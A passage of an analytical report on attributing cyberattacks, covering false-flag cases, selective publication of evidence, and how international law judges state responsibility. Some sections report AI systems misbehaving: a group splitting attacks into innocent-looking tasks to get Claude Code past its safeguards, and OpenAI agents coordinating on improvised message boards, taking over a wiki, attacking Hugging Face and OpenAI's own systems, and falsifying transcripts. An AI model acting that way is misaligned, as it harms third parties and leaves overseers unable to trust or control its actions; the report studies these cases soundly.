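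A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Somebody in France had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service at 13:46 on the day of the attack. Its recorded build time was 10:42, more than an hour and a half after the malware hit the hotels, and it no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting down a machine. Its Rich header appeared genuine. Kaspersky infers that the attackers built this copy in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. The build time could be false too, but the main argument does not depend on it.

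The discovery that the header was forged meant that the best evidence against Lazarus now suggested an impostor. Suppose again that the odds against Lazarus began at 9 to 1. An analyst who thought the matching header was 100 times more probable from Lazarus than from anyone else would have put the probability of its guilt at 92%. Now suppose that Lazarus would forge its own old header in 1% of attacks, perhaps as a double bluff, while another attacker would do so in 10%. The forged header is then only a tenth as probable from Lazarus as from another attacker, and the probability of its guilt falls to about 1%.

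Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left open who was behind the forgery. It did mention that the attackers had used NordVPN, a privacy service, and MonoVM, a hosting company, both of which Kaspersky had previously seen Sofacy (also known as Fancy Bear) use. This was weak evidence, since both services sell to the public. Anyone with a copy of the wiper can repeat the header test, so the finding of forgery does not depend on trusting Kaspersky. Readers might otherwise be suspicious of a Russian company that cleared North Korea and stopped short of accusing Russia.

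On 15 October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455, the unit behind Sandworm. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin developed parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, and that others sent deceptive emails to Olympic officials, athletes and partners. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators were retaliating after a doping scandal led to a ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed the unit "with high confidence". The charges remain allegations, and the announcement does not explain how investigators identified the two programmers. The department thanks Google, Talos, Facebook, Twitter and the authorities of several countries, so the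 evidence probably went well beyond the code. Adamov and Carlsson say that mistakes such as reusing infrastructure exposed the attackers.

If the indictment is right, the resemblance to NotPetya was the genuine clue in Talos's list, but Talos had no reliable way to tell it from the others in February 2018. Kaspersky's hint would then have pointed to the right service, the GRU, but the wrong group within it, Fancy Bear instead of Sandworm.

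### Checks that expose planted clues

Kaspersky mainly checked a clue by comparing it with the rest of the file, and the same approach exposed an earlier deception. In 2015 attackers targeted institutions in Peru with malware signed with the same stolen certificate as Stuxnet. The certificate had expired in June 2010, years before they built the malware, so it could not help the malware get past security checks. The only use Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could imagine for it was to throw suspicion on Stuxnet's makers. They could not explain how the attackers had obtained it.

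Analysts should also ask who could have known about a clue when the attack took place. In Duqu 2.0, an espionage program that infected Kaspersky, one component responded to the secret phrase "ugly.gorilla". This was the nickname of Wang Dong, a Chinese military officer whom the United States had publicly indicted in 2014, so anyone who read the news could have used it. Another version of the component used "romanian.antihacker" instead. The program's structure resembled that of the original Duqu, which was much harder to copy because its source code was not public.

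Contradictory clues may be planted, but they can also have innocent explanations. Cloud Atlas, a 2014 campaign, attacked mostly Russian targets. Its phone malware contained Arabic text in one version, Hindi in another, and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen". Most of the IP addresses its operators used were in South Korea, but they belonged to hijacked home routers. The attackers may have borrowed code from several countries or planted the phrases. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade gave more weight to the choice of targets, the bait documents and a nearly identical method of compressing data, which all linked the campaign to an earlier one called Red October.

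When a group claims an attack, analysts can look for its history. CyberCaliphate, which posed as a group of Islamic State supporters, took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015. It had no known history before December 2014. It published the stolen data on a website in a block of IP addresses that Sofacy had used. A genuine new group would also have had no history, so the addresses were more useful evidence.

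The same paper shows how easily analysts can see a false flag where there may be none. Many researchers thought the Yemen Cyber Army, which hacked Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry in 2015, was a front for Iran. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suggest Sofacy instead, because the Yemen Cyber Army registered its websites using a Russian email service and used hosting that Sofacy also favoured. But many unrelated customers use such services. They admit they have no solid proof, and their clues would fare badly under the tests they apply to other people's. A claim that a clue was planted needs evidence of planting, such as the Olympic Destroyer header. Without that requirement, an analyst could dismiss any inconvenient clue as planted.

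Finally, analysts should collect as many copies and early records as they can. The forgers in the Olympics case had to get every file right, and they apparently forgot one. In the Turla case, a record of which program had installed the Chinese malware would have exposed the deception.

### Whether AI makes false flags cheaper

The argument that AI lets less skilled attackers imitate other groups is strong for clues made of text, such as comments, error messages and coding habits. Untrained forgers in the experiment by Simko and colleagues managed such imitation without AI, but a language model can do similar work in seconds and in many languages. It could also help a forger find inconsistencies like the one that exposed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer.

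The cases reported in 2025 and 2026 offer little direct evidence that attackers are doing this to frame one another. The nearest example is the influence platform Google investigated, but its operators wanted to pass as local people, not to blame a rival hacking group. Nobody has shown that the Russian comments in exploit_agent were planted. Some OpenAI agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but METR did not report that they had tried to implicate another company.

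AI tools also give investigators more evidence. Operators who instruct their agents in writing create records that earlier hackers, who typed commands themselves, would not have left, such as the session histories in the South Korean case and Vapor Panda's transcripts.

These examples do not settle the matter, because investigators would record a successful false flag as a correct attribution to the group the forger meant to blame. The absence of proven AI-made false flags could therefore mean that attackers seldom try them or that analysts seldom catch them. The Cipher Brief argues that a false flag can also work without fooling intelligence services, if it weakens the public's trust in attribution and, with it, the political will to respond.

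Until there is better evidence, analysts can lower the likelihood ratio for anything a model could write and rely more on clues that AI does not make easier to fake. Suppose investigators have the three easily imitated clues from the calculation, worth 1.5 each, and also prove that the attacker controlled a private server the suspect had used two years earlier. If that finding is 50 times more probable when the suspect is responsible, the probability rises from 27% to 95%. An impostor could still break into the suspect's server and use it, just as Turla used somebody else's malware. But the impostor would have to find the server and get into it before the attack, and investigators could look for traces of that intrusion.

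## When the accuser chooses which evidence to publish

Readers of a public attribution can weigh only the evidence the accuser has released. Governments, security companies and AI developers usually have far more evidence than they publish, and they may leave out clues that point to someone else. The attribution can then mislead readers even if every published clue is true.

### How true clues can mislead

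Suppose an analyst compares an attack with the habits of one hacking group. The analyst checks 100 features, such as the tools, the working hours and the wording of error messages. Each feature has a 5% chance of matching the group even if the group is innocent. Five features match, and the analyst publishes only those. A reader who assumes that the analyst made just five checks will put the chance of five matches with an innocent group at

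0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. But with 100 checks, an innocent group matches five features on average. If the features are independent, the chance of at least five matches is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.56

Here k runs from 0 to 4, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of 100. More than half of innocent groups would therefore match at least as well.

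The 95 unpublished results can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the real culprit would match each feature only 20% of the time, because hackers often change their tools. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the five published matches together favour guilt by about 1,000 to 1. Each mismatch has a ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which only slightly favours innocence. But with 95 mismatches, all 100 results together favour innocence by about 12,000 to 1.

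An analyst can also select the suspect. If the analyst compares the attack with 20 innocent groups, each has a 2.8% chance of matching ten or more of the 100 features, but the chance that at least one does is about 44%. Ten matches look like strong evidence to readers who don't know that the analyst also checked 19 other groups.

The published evidence can be one-sided even if the accuser is honest. Analysts tend to write down matches and forget mismatches, because each mismatch seems uninteresting on its own.

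### Anthropic's accusation of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude Code assistant to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operators split the attacks into innocent-looking tasks and posed as employees of security firms. The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

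The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. But the company's 13-page report gives no reasons for blaming China, and it contains no internet addresses, file hashes or other indicators of compromise.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for attributing the campaign to China in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets suited the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not reveal all the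 evidence that pointed to China.

Infrastructure overlap could be the strongest of these clues, but its value depends on details Anthropic withheld. If GTG-1002 used a private server that a known group had controlled, the link would be hard to explain away. If both had merely rented machines from the same hosting company, thousands of other customers would match too. Activity during office hours is weaker evidence, because a private contractor could work the same hours as a ministry.

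The holiday is hard to identify without dates. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned the accounts over the next ten days, but mainland China had no national public holiday between early June and 1 October that year. The operation may have started much earlier than September or continued into October, or Klein may have meant a minor holiday. A published chart of daily activity would have settled the question.

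Some critics wanted information that would help protect networks, and others wanted evidence for the accusation itself. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators and nothing that defenders could act on. Investigators usually publish indicators so that other organisations can look for the same attack, as Toby Murray explains in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which would show how much the AI had contributed. A consultant quoted by The Stack said that Anthropic had not offered a single "attribution hint". Publishing indicators would have met the first demand but only part of the second, because a list of addresses does not show who rented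 them.

Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information from the news site BleepingComputer, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Those recipients, unlike the general public, could check the claims against their own logs.

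China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that collects controversies about companies. Such a denial is weak evidence because Beijing would probably issue one whether or not the accusation was true.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, since the company was likely to notice them and they could run their own. She suggested that they had wanted to be seen. Using the American model would also fit an impostor, or a contractor who didn't care much about secrecy. Anthropic's report discusses no other suspect.

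Later events have answered part of Saade's objection. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt found Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek being used in another espionage campaign that they linked to China. According to Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026), they found an open folder containing stolen source code, the operators' logs and documentation in simplified Chinese. If Hunt is right, Chinese spies do use Claude, which makes Anthropic's account more plausible but does not connect GTG-1002 with the Chinese state.

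Other apparent support only repeated Anthropic's accusation. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. On 17 December 2025, two subcommittees of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the case, with an Anthropic researcher among the four witnesses. Anthropic, MITRE and the hearing therefore count as one source. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* presented the accusation as established fact and referred to about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had described victims in several countries.

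Anthropic gave readers more information the following year. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a group that attacked Ukrainian and European governments. The company says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, another name for the Russian hackers known as APT29, and it gives one operator's online handle. Outsiders can compare the public reports with Anthropic's account.

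### An investigation on the developer's terms

In the Hugging Face case the company whose agents had done the damage also held most of the evidence. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine it on these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days in three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026; the original plan was two days |
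| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Data | Supplied by OpenAI; no direct access to its systems and no chance to question the prototype |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The period OpenAI chose excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI told METR that it had started with 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package server, on that day. METR had no mandate to check this. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

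Nearly all the agents' posts on DseWiki, the German wiki, also fell outside the period. Some researchers METR interviewed said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but METR's report of 26 August does not mention the wiki. OpenAI first acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, the day after outside researchers exposed it. By then, 76 days had passed since people using OpenAI's network addresses began visiting the site.

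Those visitors may not have immediately understood what they were seeing, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose its dates to hide the wiki. But for nine days the public could read an independent report on the July attack without knowing that thousands of the company's agents had already taken over someone else's website. A reader could easily have mistaken the attack for a single lapse.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain and of the flaws that the agents exploited. This search probably under-represented agents that saw the message board but declined to join the attack, so the sample could not support an estimate of how many agents joined.

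METR pointed out the gaps in a draft, and OpenAI invited the investigators back. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had picked by searching only for the message board's name. METR could now count the agents that did not take part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. This figure still covers only agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and METR could not say what the rest would have done.

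The late data also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, and that a later agent with a similar name had coordinated much of the work. They did not have time to repeat all their earlier experiments on the larger dataset, so some findings in the published report rest on the smaller one.

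OpenAI's redactions were easier to judge because METR described them. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 to be published. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. It also marked where OpenAI had removed details of how the prototype was trained. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

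METR admits that it wants AI companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its judgment while it negotiated the wording and redactions. It still stands by its claims about what the agents did, how they cooperated and what reasons they gave during the period it covered. It is less sure of its understanding than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. It does not vouch for OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

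METR has given the most trustworthy public account of the July attack, partly because its investigators could ask for more data and got it. But that access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A company with more to hide could have sent the same 285 transcripts and ended the visit after two days.

### Breaches at American agencies

Outsiders could check one American accusation against China in 2026, and it turned out to be overstated. On 26 August the Justice Department seized three internet domains it tied to a Chinese company. CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* reported, citing an FBI agent's affidavit, that the hacking ran from 2018 to 2026. The department's announcement listed the US Senate and other government bodies among the victims.

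Two days later, the Justice Department edited its announcement to call the agencies targets (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*). Intelligence services try to get into federal agencies all the time, so being a target means much less than being a victim. The department explained that the new wording reflected the allegations in the affidavit. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, the affidavit had never alleged that the agencies were breached. Anyone could have found the error by comparing the announcement with the affidavit.

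The accusation that followed in December came without such a document. On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind recent breaches of systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The hackers had used ARTEX, the publicly released AI attack tool. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, notes that early signs had pointed to China in November and that officials had since become more confident. They did not publicly explain why. The CIA, the FBI and CISA would not comment.

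The reported clues are of uneven quality:

- **The tool:** In the CIA case the use of ARTEX was the main early clue, along with technical features that officials did not describe, according to Newsbomb's *Στο στόχαστρο CIA και FBI από Κινέζους χάκερς*. But Microsoft had seen North Korean and criminal groups use it as well as Chinese ones, so the tool alone proves little.
- **Hours and targets:** Specialists also relied on the times when the hackers were active and the networks they chose, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary.
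- **A rented server:** The Texas security company SpyCloud gave the newspaper research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Evidence of this kind could be much stronger, since such servers have held operators' own instructions in other ARTEX cases.

Evidence about targets can have the same selection problem as the 100 features. ARTEX typically launches many attacks on known flaws that its targets have not yet fixed. If one attacker tried 200 networks roughly at random and got into a dozen, including those of the CIA and the FBI, officials who mentioned only those two would make an opportunist look like a spy. Analysts would need the full list of attempts, including the failures, to know whether the hackers preferred American secrets.

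The harm is also uncertain. The breach at the CIA involved a system that analysed open sources and held no classified material, and officials thought some of the attacks might only have tested the defences. China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposes hacking and accused its critics of spreading disinformation to smear the country, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

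### China's accusations against the United States

Chinese officials also make such accusations and publish them selectively. In the Daily Herald, the embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu accused the United States of long-running, large-scale attacks on China. He cited a Chinese government-backed report that American spies had penetrated Chinese mobile networks, SIM cards and phones.

An earlier Chinese accusation relied on much the same reasoning as Anthropic's. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. It argued that nearly all the attacks fell within the American working day, and that the attackers were idle at weekends and on American holidays such as Independence Day. It also matched their tools with those that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Those tools had been public for years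 by then, so the match was weaker evidence than it looked unless investigators could show that the attackers used them before the leak.

Anyone who accepts activity that matches office hours and holidays as evidence against Beijing has to accept it against Washington too, and the objection that an impostor could fake this pattern applies to both cases. Neither accuser released the complete activity logs.

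American officials have acknowledged trying to get into Chinese networks for intelligence. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* quotes President Trump as saying "We spy on China, they spy on us" in response to the December report. Such admissions make it more likely that some Chinese accusations are true, but they don't show that any particular accusation is correct.

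### Reasons for secrecy

Accusers often have good reasons to hold evidence back. A government that publishes an intercepted message tells the sender that somebody is listening and may lose a source that took years to develop. Victims' logs contain personal data and can reveal weaknesses that the victim has not fixed. Publishing the addresses of an attacker's servers during an operation lets the attacker move to new ones before defenders have found every infected machine. AI developers also want to keep their detection methods from the people they are trying to detect, and details of their models from competitors.

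Some of these reasons expire sooner than others. An intelligence source may need protection for decades, but a list of servers is usually out of date within months. Anthropic had banned GTG-1002's accounts about seven weeks before it published, so releasing old addresses would probably have done it little harm. Anthropic could argue that the group was still using some of those addresses against victims it could not see, since it observes only the use of Claude. In that case, it could have released the addresses later.

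Secrecy also helps an accuser whose case is weak, and outsiders cannot easily tell when that is the reason for it. International law does not clearly oblige a state to publish its evidence, so the accuser usually decides how much to disclose.

### What accusers can disclose

Raw data helps most, because other analysts can repeat the accuser's tests and try explanations the accuser never considered. They could repeat the tests on the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, for example. But an accuser can select raw data as easily as conclusions. Following a simple rule for what to release, such as every log entry from one server between two dates, protects better against selective release. OpenAI's second set of transcripts was more useful than its first for the same reason.

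In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) expects AI-written malware to make it much harder to group attacks by the attackers' habits. If he is right, outsiders may soon have fewer clues of their own, and public attributions will depend more on records that only the accuser holds.

Negative findings are easier to publish and reveal almost nothing secret. The analyst in the example could write, "We checked 100 features against 20 groups. This group matched five, and the next closest matched four." Readers would see that the case was weak without learning what any of the features were. An accuser can also publish the table its analysts used to compare competing hypotheses, blacking out the secret entries but leaving their ratings visible.

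An accuser who cannot yet release the evidence can publish a hash of the complete file on the day of the accusation. When the file comes out years later, readers can check it against the hash.

A redaction statement should specify what kind of material was removed, who removed it, and whether it would have affected the conclusions. It is most useful when it comes from someone other than the party that removed the material, as METR's did. Even then, readers should know whether whoever wrote it will need that party's cooperation in future.

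Independent replication requires a second team that gathers its own evidence and does not start from the first team's answer. ConnectWise agreed with Microsoft about who was behind its breach, but this was not independent replication because ConnectWise had relied partly on Microsoft's intelligence. When the evidence has to stay secret, the accuser can give outside reviewers access to all of it and let them choose their own search terms.

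A second team could easily test the analyst's accusation by writing down 100 different features, checking them all and reporting how many match. An innocent group would match about five again, and the real culprit about 20.

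## How disputed accusations between states are judged

When one state accuses another of a cyberattack and the other denies it, no court or agency automatically takes up the case. The accuser decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. International law has rules on when a state is responsible and some guidance on how much proof a court should require, but a state can usually prevent an outside body from applying them.

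### When an operation counts as a state's act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which is practice that states accept as binding. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for a cyber operation only if the operation legally counts as the state's own act and breaks an obligation the state owes to another state.

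Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. If GRU officers wrote Olympic Destroyer as part of their job, as US prosecutors allege, it was Russia's act whether or not the president approved it. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority while acting in an official capacity, but not to purely private conduct. If North Korean military hackers released WannaCry to make money for themselves, it might not be North Korea's act, though their use of the unit's servers and tools would make that explanation harder to accept.

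Under Article 8, the conduct of people who hold no official position is the state's act if they carry it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Xu Zewei, the alleged Hafnium hacker, worked for a private company. If officers of the Ministry of State Security ordered him to carry out particular intrusions, as prosecutors allege, those intrusions were China's acts, regardless of who controlled the company.

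Without proof of such orders, the accuser has to show control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, decided the leading case, *Nicaragua v. United States*, in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped them choose targets. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and arming the contras.

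Suppose an intelligence service pays a hacking group every month, supplies its malware and gives it a list of 50 companies to spy on. The group then breaks into a hospital that is not on the list and wipes its records. Under the *Nicaragua* test, the payments, the malware and the list would not be enough to attribute the hospital attack to the state. The accuser would need evidence that the service directed that attack, such as messages it sent the group while the attack was under way. The state might still be responsible for supplying the malware, as the United States was for arming the contras.

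The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the *Tadić* case (1999), which was whether a state had "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state had to help plan the group's military activity as well as pay for it, but did not have to order each act. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Some writers want to adapt the control tests to computers with terms such as "virtual control". Kenny (2020), in *International Accountability Mechanisms*, summarised a Chatham House workshop where legal scholar Yael Ronen doubted that separate rules for cyber operations were feasible.

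Much of the evidence in public attributions does not show whether a state controlled the attack. Shared tools, activity during office hours and targets that suit a government's interests may link a group to that government without showing that it directed a particular attack. Kenny studied 13 attributions by states and found that their statements often don't separate linking an attack to a group from linking the group to a state. Even written instructions to AI agents, like those in Vapor Panda's transcripts, show only what the operator wanted, and Article 8 also requires evidence of who gave the operator orders.

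### How much proof the Court has wanted

The ICJ has never adopted one standard of proof. In Ronen's review of its judgments, the Court's descriptions of the proof required range from "sufficient certainty" to "fully conclusive" evidence, and it has generally required more proof for graver charges. In the Bosnian genocide case, it required fully conclusive evidence both that the crimes had happened and that they were Serbia's acts.

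The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) resembles a cyber dispute because the evidence was on the accused state's territory. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain alleged that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay them, but the Court found this unproved. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge, and it had not warned the ships. Britain still bore the burden of proof, but the Court let it rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left no reasonable doubt.

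That reasoning would help a victim that cannot search servers in another country. But the inference is weaker for computers, because a government can watch a narrow strait much more easily than every rented server on its territory.

*Corfu Channel* also involved secret and unlawfully obtained evidence. The Court ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, but it still used what the sweep had found. When Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court did not hold the refusal against it. European and Chinese lawyers still disagree about covertly obtained evidence, according to the Sino-European Expert Working Group. This matters in cyber cases because much of the evidence would come from one government hacking another.

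The closest precedent for attributing an attack by matching malware is the *Oil Platforms* case (2003). After a mine damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf in 1988, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence. Its main evidence was that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Like a matching serial number, a function shared between two pieces of malware can show where the code came from without showing who used it.

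Those charges concerned the use of force, for which Ronen thinks the Court has in effect required "clear and convincing" evidence. Most cyber operations are less serious, and she suggests that a lower standard, "more likely than not", might suit them. The choice of standard would decide many cases. In the earlier calculation with 100 equally plausible groups, three independent clues raised the probability of the suspect's guilt to 56%, which would meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

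Some proposals would make the accused state disprove the charge, since it often holds the records. The Court has refused to shift the burden of proof for that reason, and a state could hardly prove that none of its officials hacked anyone. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), however, the Court expected the accused state to cooperate by providing evidence it held.

The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, by agreeing to submit that dispute, by joining a treaty that sends certain disputes to the Court, or by making a general declaration that accepts its jurisdiction. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with such a declaration in force. The United States had one when Nicaragua sued it, but stopped taking part after the Court ruled that it could hear the case, and then withdrew the declaration. Iran brought *Oil Platforms* under a 1955 friendship treaty with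 the United States, which Washington has since ended. China would therefore need US consent to sue over Northwestern Polytechnical University, and the United States would need China's consent to sue over the ARTEX breaches.

### Whether an accuser must show its evidence

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The group added that signs that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame that state. It did not say how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it.

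In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate on 22 July, Russia's delegate cites General Assembly resolution 73/27 of 2018 as requiring accusers to provide evidence. The resolution repeats the 2015 wording. The delegate also argues that such voluntary rules should become legally binding, which implies that they are not binding yet.

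The United States, Britain and France have all publicly rejected a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind an accusation. The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, did so in 2016, the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, in 2018, and the French defence ministry in 2019. None of the three claims a right to accuse without grounds. A state that responds with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, breaks the law itself if it has blamed the wrong state.

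An accuser runs little risk in practice of having to answer for a mistake, because somebody has to establish the mistake first. Condemning a government or expelling its diplomats is lawful whether or not the accusation is true, so a victim state that goes no further never has to prove its case in law. Participants in Kenny's workshop knew of no state that had publicly made the legal case for countermeasures against a cyber operation.

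As a compromise between publishing all its evidence and showing none, an accuser could show it privately to the accused, or to a third state that both trust. Members of the Sino-European group agree that states must substantiate allegations but differ on how strictly, especially when the accuser plans countermeasures. In the July debate, Indonesia wanted attribution to follow technical standards and never be used as a political tool, while Costa Rica favoured voluntary transparency.

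Governments have not settled on common standards. Participants at a Geneva workshop in May 2026 were still discussing whether such standards, or at least some guidance, were feasible, according to the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026). *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published their own positions on how international law applies in cyberspace by October. Including states covered only by a joint African or European position brings the total above 100.

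### Indictments and sanctions

A government that wants to do more than protest usually accuses people and organisations, because its own courts and officials can act against them without the other state's consent.

| Procedure | Who is accused | Proof required | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | A state | No fixed standard | Nobody, unless the accuser allows it |
| US indictment | Individuals or companies | Probable cause | A grand jury that hears only the prosecution |
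| US conviction | Individuals or companies | Beyond reasonable doubt | A jury or judge, after a defence |
| EU cyber sanctions | Individuals or organisations | "Sufficiently solid" evidence | EU courts, if the accused sues |
| ICJ judgment | A state | Higher for graver charges | The Court, if both states have consented |

States seldom back their accusations with technical evidence, and Kenny identifies US indictments as the exception. These indictments often describe the hackers and their links to a government in detail, which lets outsiders check some of the claims. But few of the defendants ever appear in an American court, so defence lawyers rarely get to challenge the evidence. A conviction could still be useful to an international tribunal, because under Article 4, proof that an officer hacked a target while on duty also shows that the state did.

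The European Union's cyber sanctions, created in 2019, freeze assets and ban travel, and all member states must agree on each name. EU judges have removed people from other sanctions lists because the stated reasons were too vague, so officials need evidence that would hold up in court. This is difficult when the evidence is secret intelligence, because the person listed must be able to answer the case against them.

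The EU's rules on cyber sanctions distinguish imposing sanctions from holding a state responsible. The EU first imposed sanctions under these rules in July 2020, and its list included Chosun Expo, the front company linked to WannaCry, and Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Formally, the EU sanctioned part of the Russian military without finding Russia responsible for the attacks.

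### What the UN Global Mechanism can do

States can discuss a disputed accusation at the UN's Global Mechanism on cybersecurity, a permanent forum open to all 193 member states, but the forum cannot rule on it. The Mechanism replaced a series of temporary groups, held its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 and first met in full from 20 to 24 July.

The UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity needs consensus on both procedure and substance, according to *The UN's Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle* (Pavlova and Painter, 2025). A finding against Russia would therefore need Russia's agreement. The forum's two smaller working groups can only make recommendations to the full session, according to *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the European think tank interface.

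The July session showed how the forum handles accusations. Ukraine opened the 22 July meeting by calling a Russian speech from the day before disinformation, and its delegate asked to "report" the case. The chair thanked her and moved to the next item. Later that day, Ukraine accused a permanent member of the Security Council of systematic cyberattacks. Cuba usually sides with Russia in this forum, but it was right when it complained that no multilateral body could impartially determine where an incident came from.

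States barred many of the people who investigate attacks from attending. They blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied, and one objection was enough to exclude an applicant. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that Russia alone objected to 43. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) that European countries rejected some Russian applicants too.

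The working groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. One will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure and the other how to help states build their defences, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Neither topic is attribution. interface suggests the peaceful settlement of disputes as a possible subject for the groups' third and fourth years, and Kommersant reports that Russia also wants the forum to work on disputes over computer attacks. interface and Russia would want different things from that work, so they could agree on the subject without agreeing on a procedure.

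For now, the forum's most useful tool in a dispute is probably its directory of contacts in each government. A victim could use it to ask another state to preserve a server or explain suspicious traffic before accusing anyone in public. Pavlova and Painter warn that it will work only if governments keep their entries current and use the directory in a crisis.

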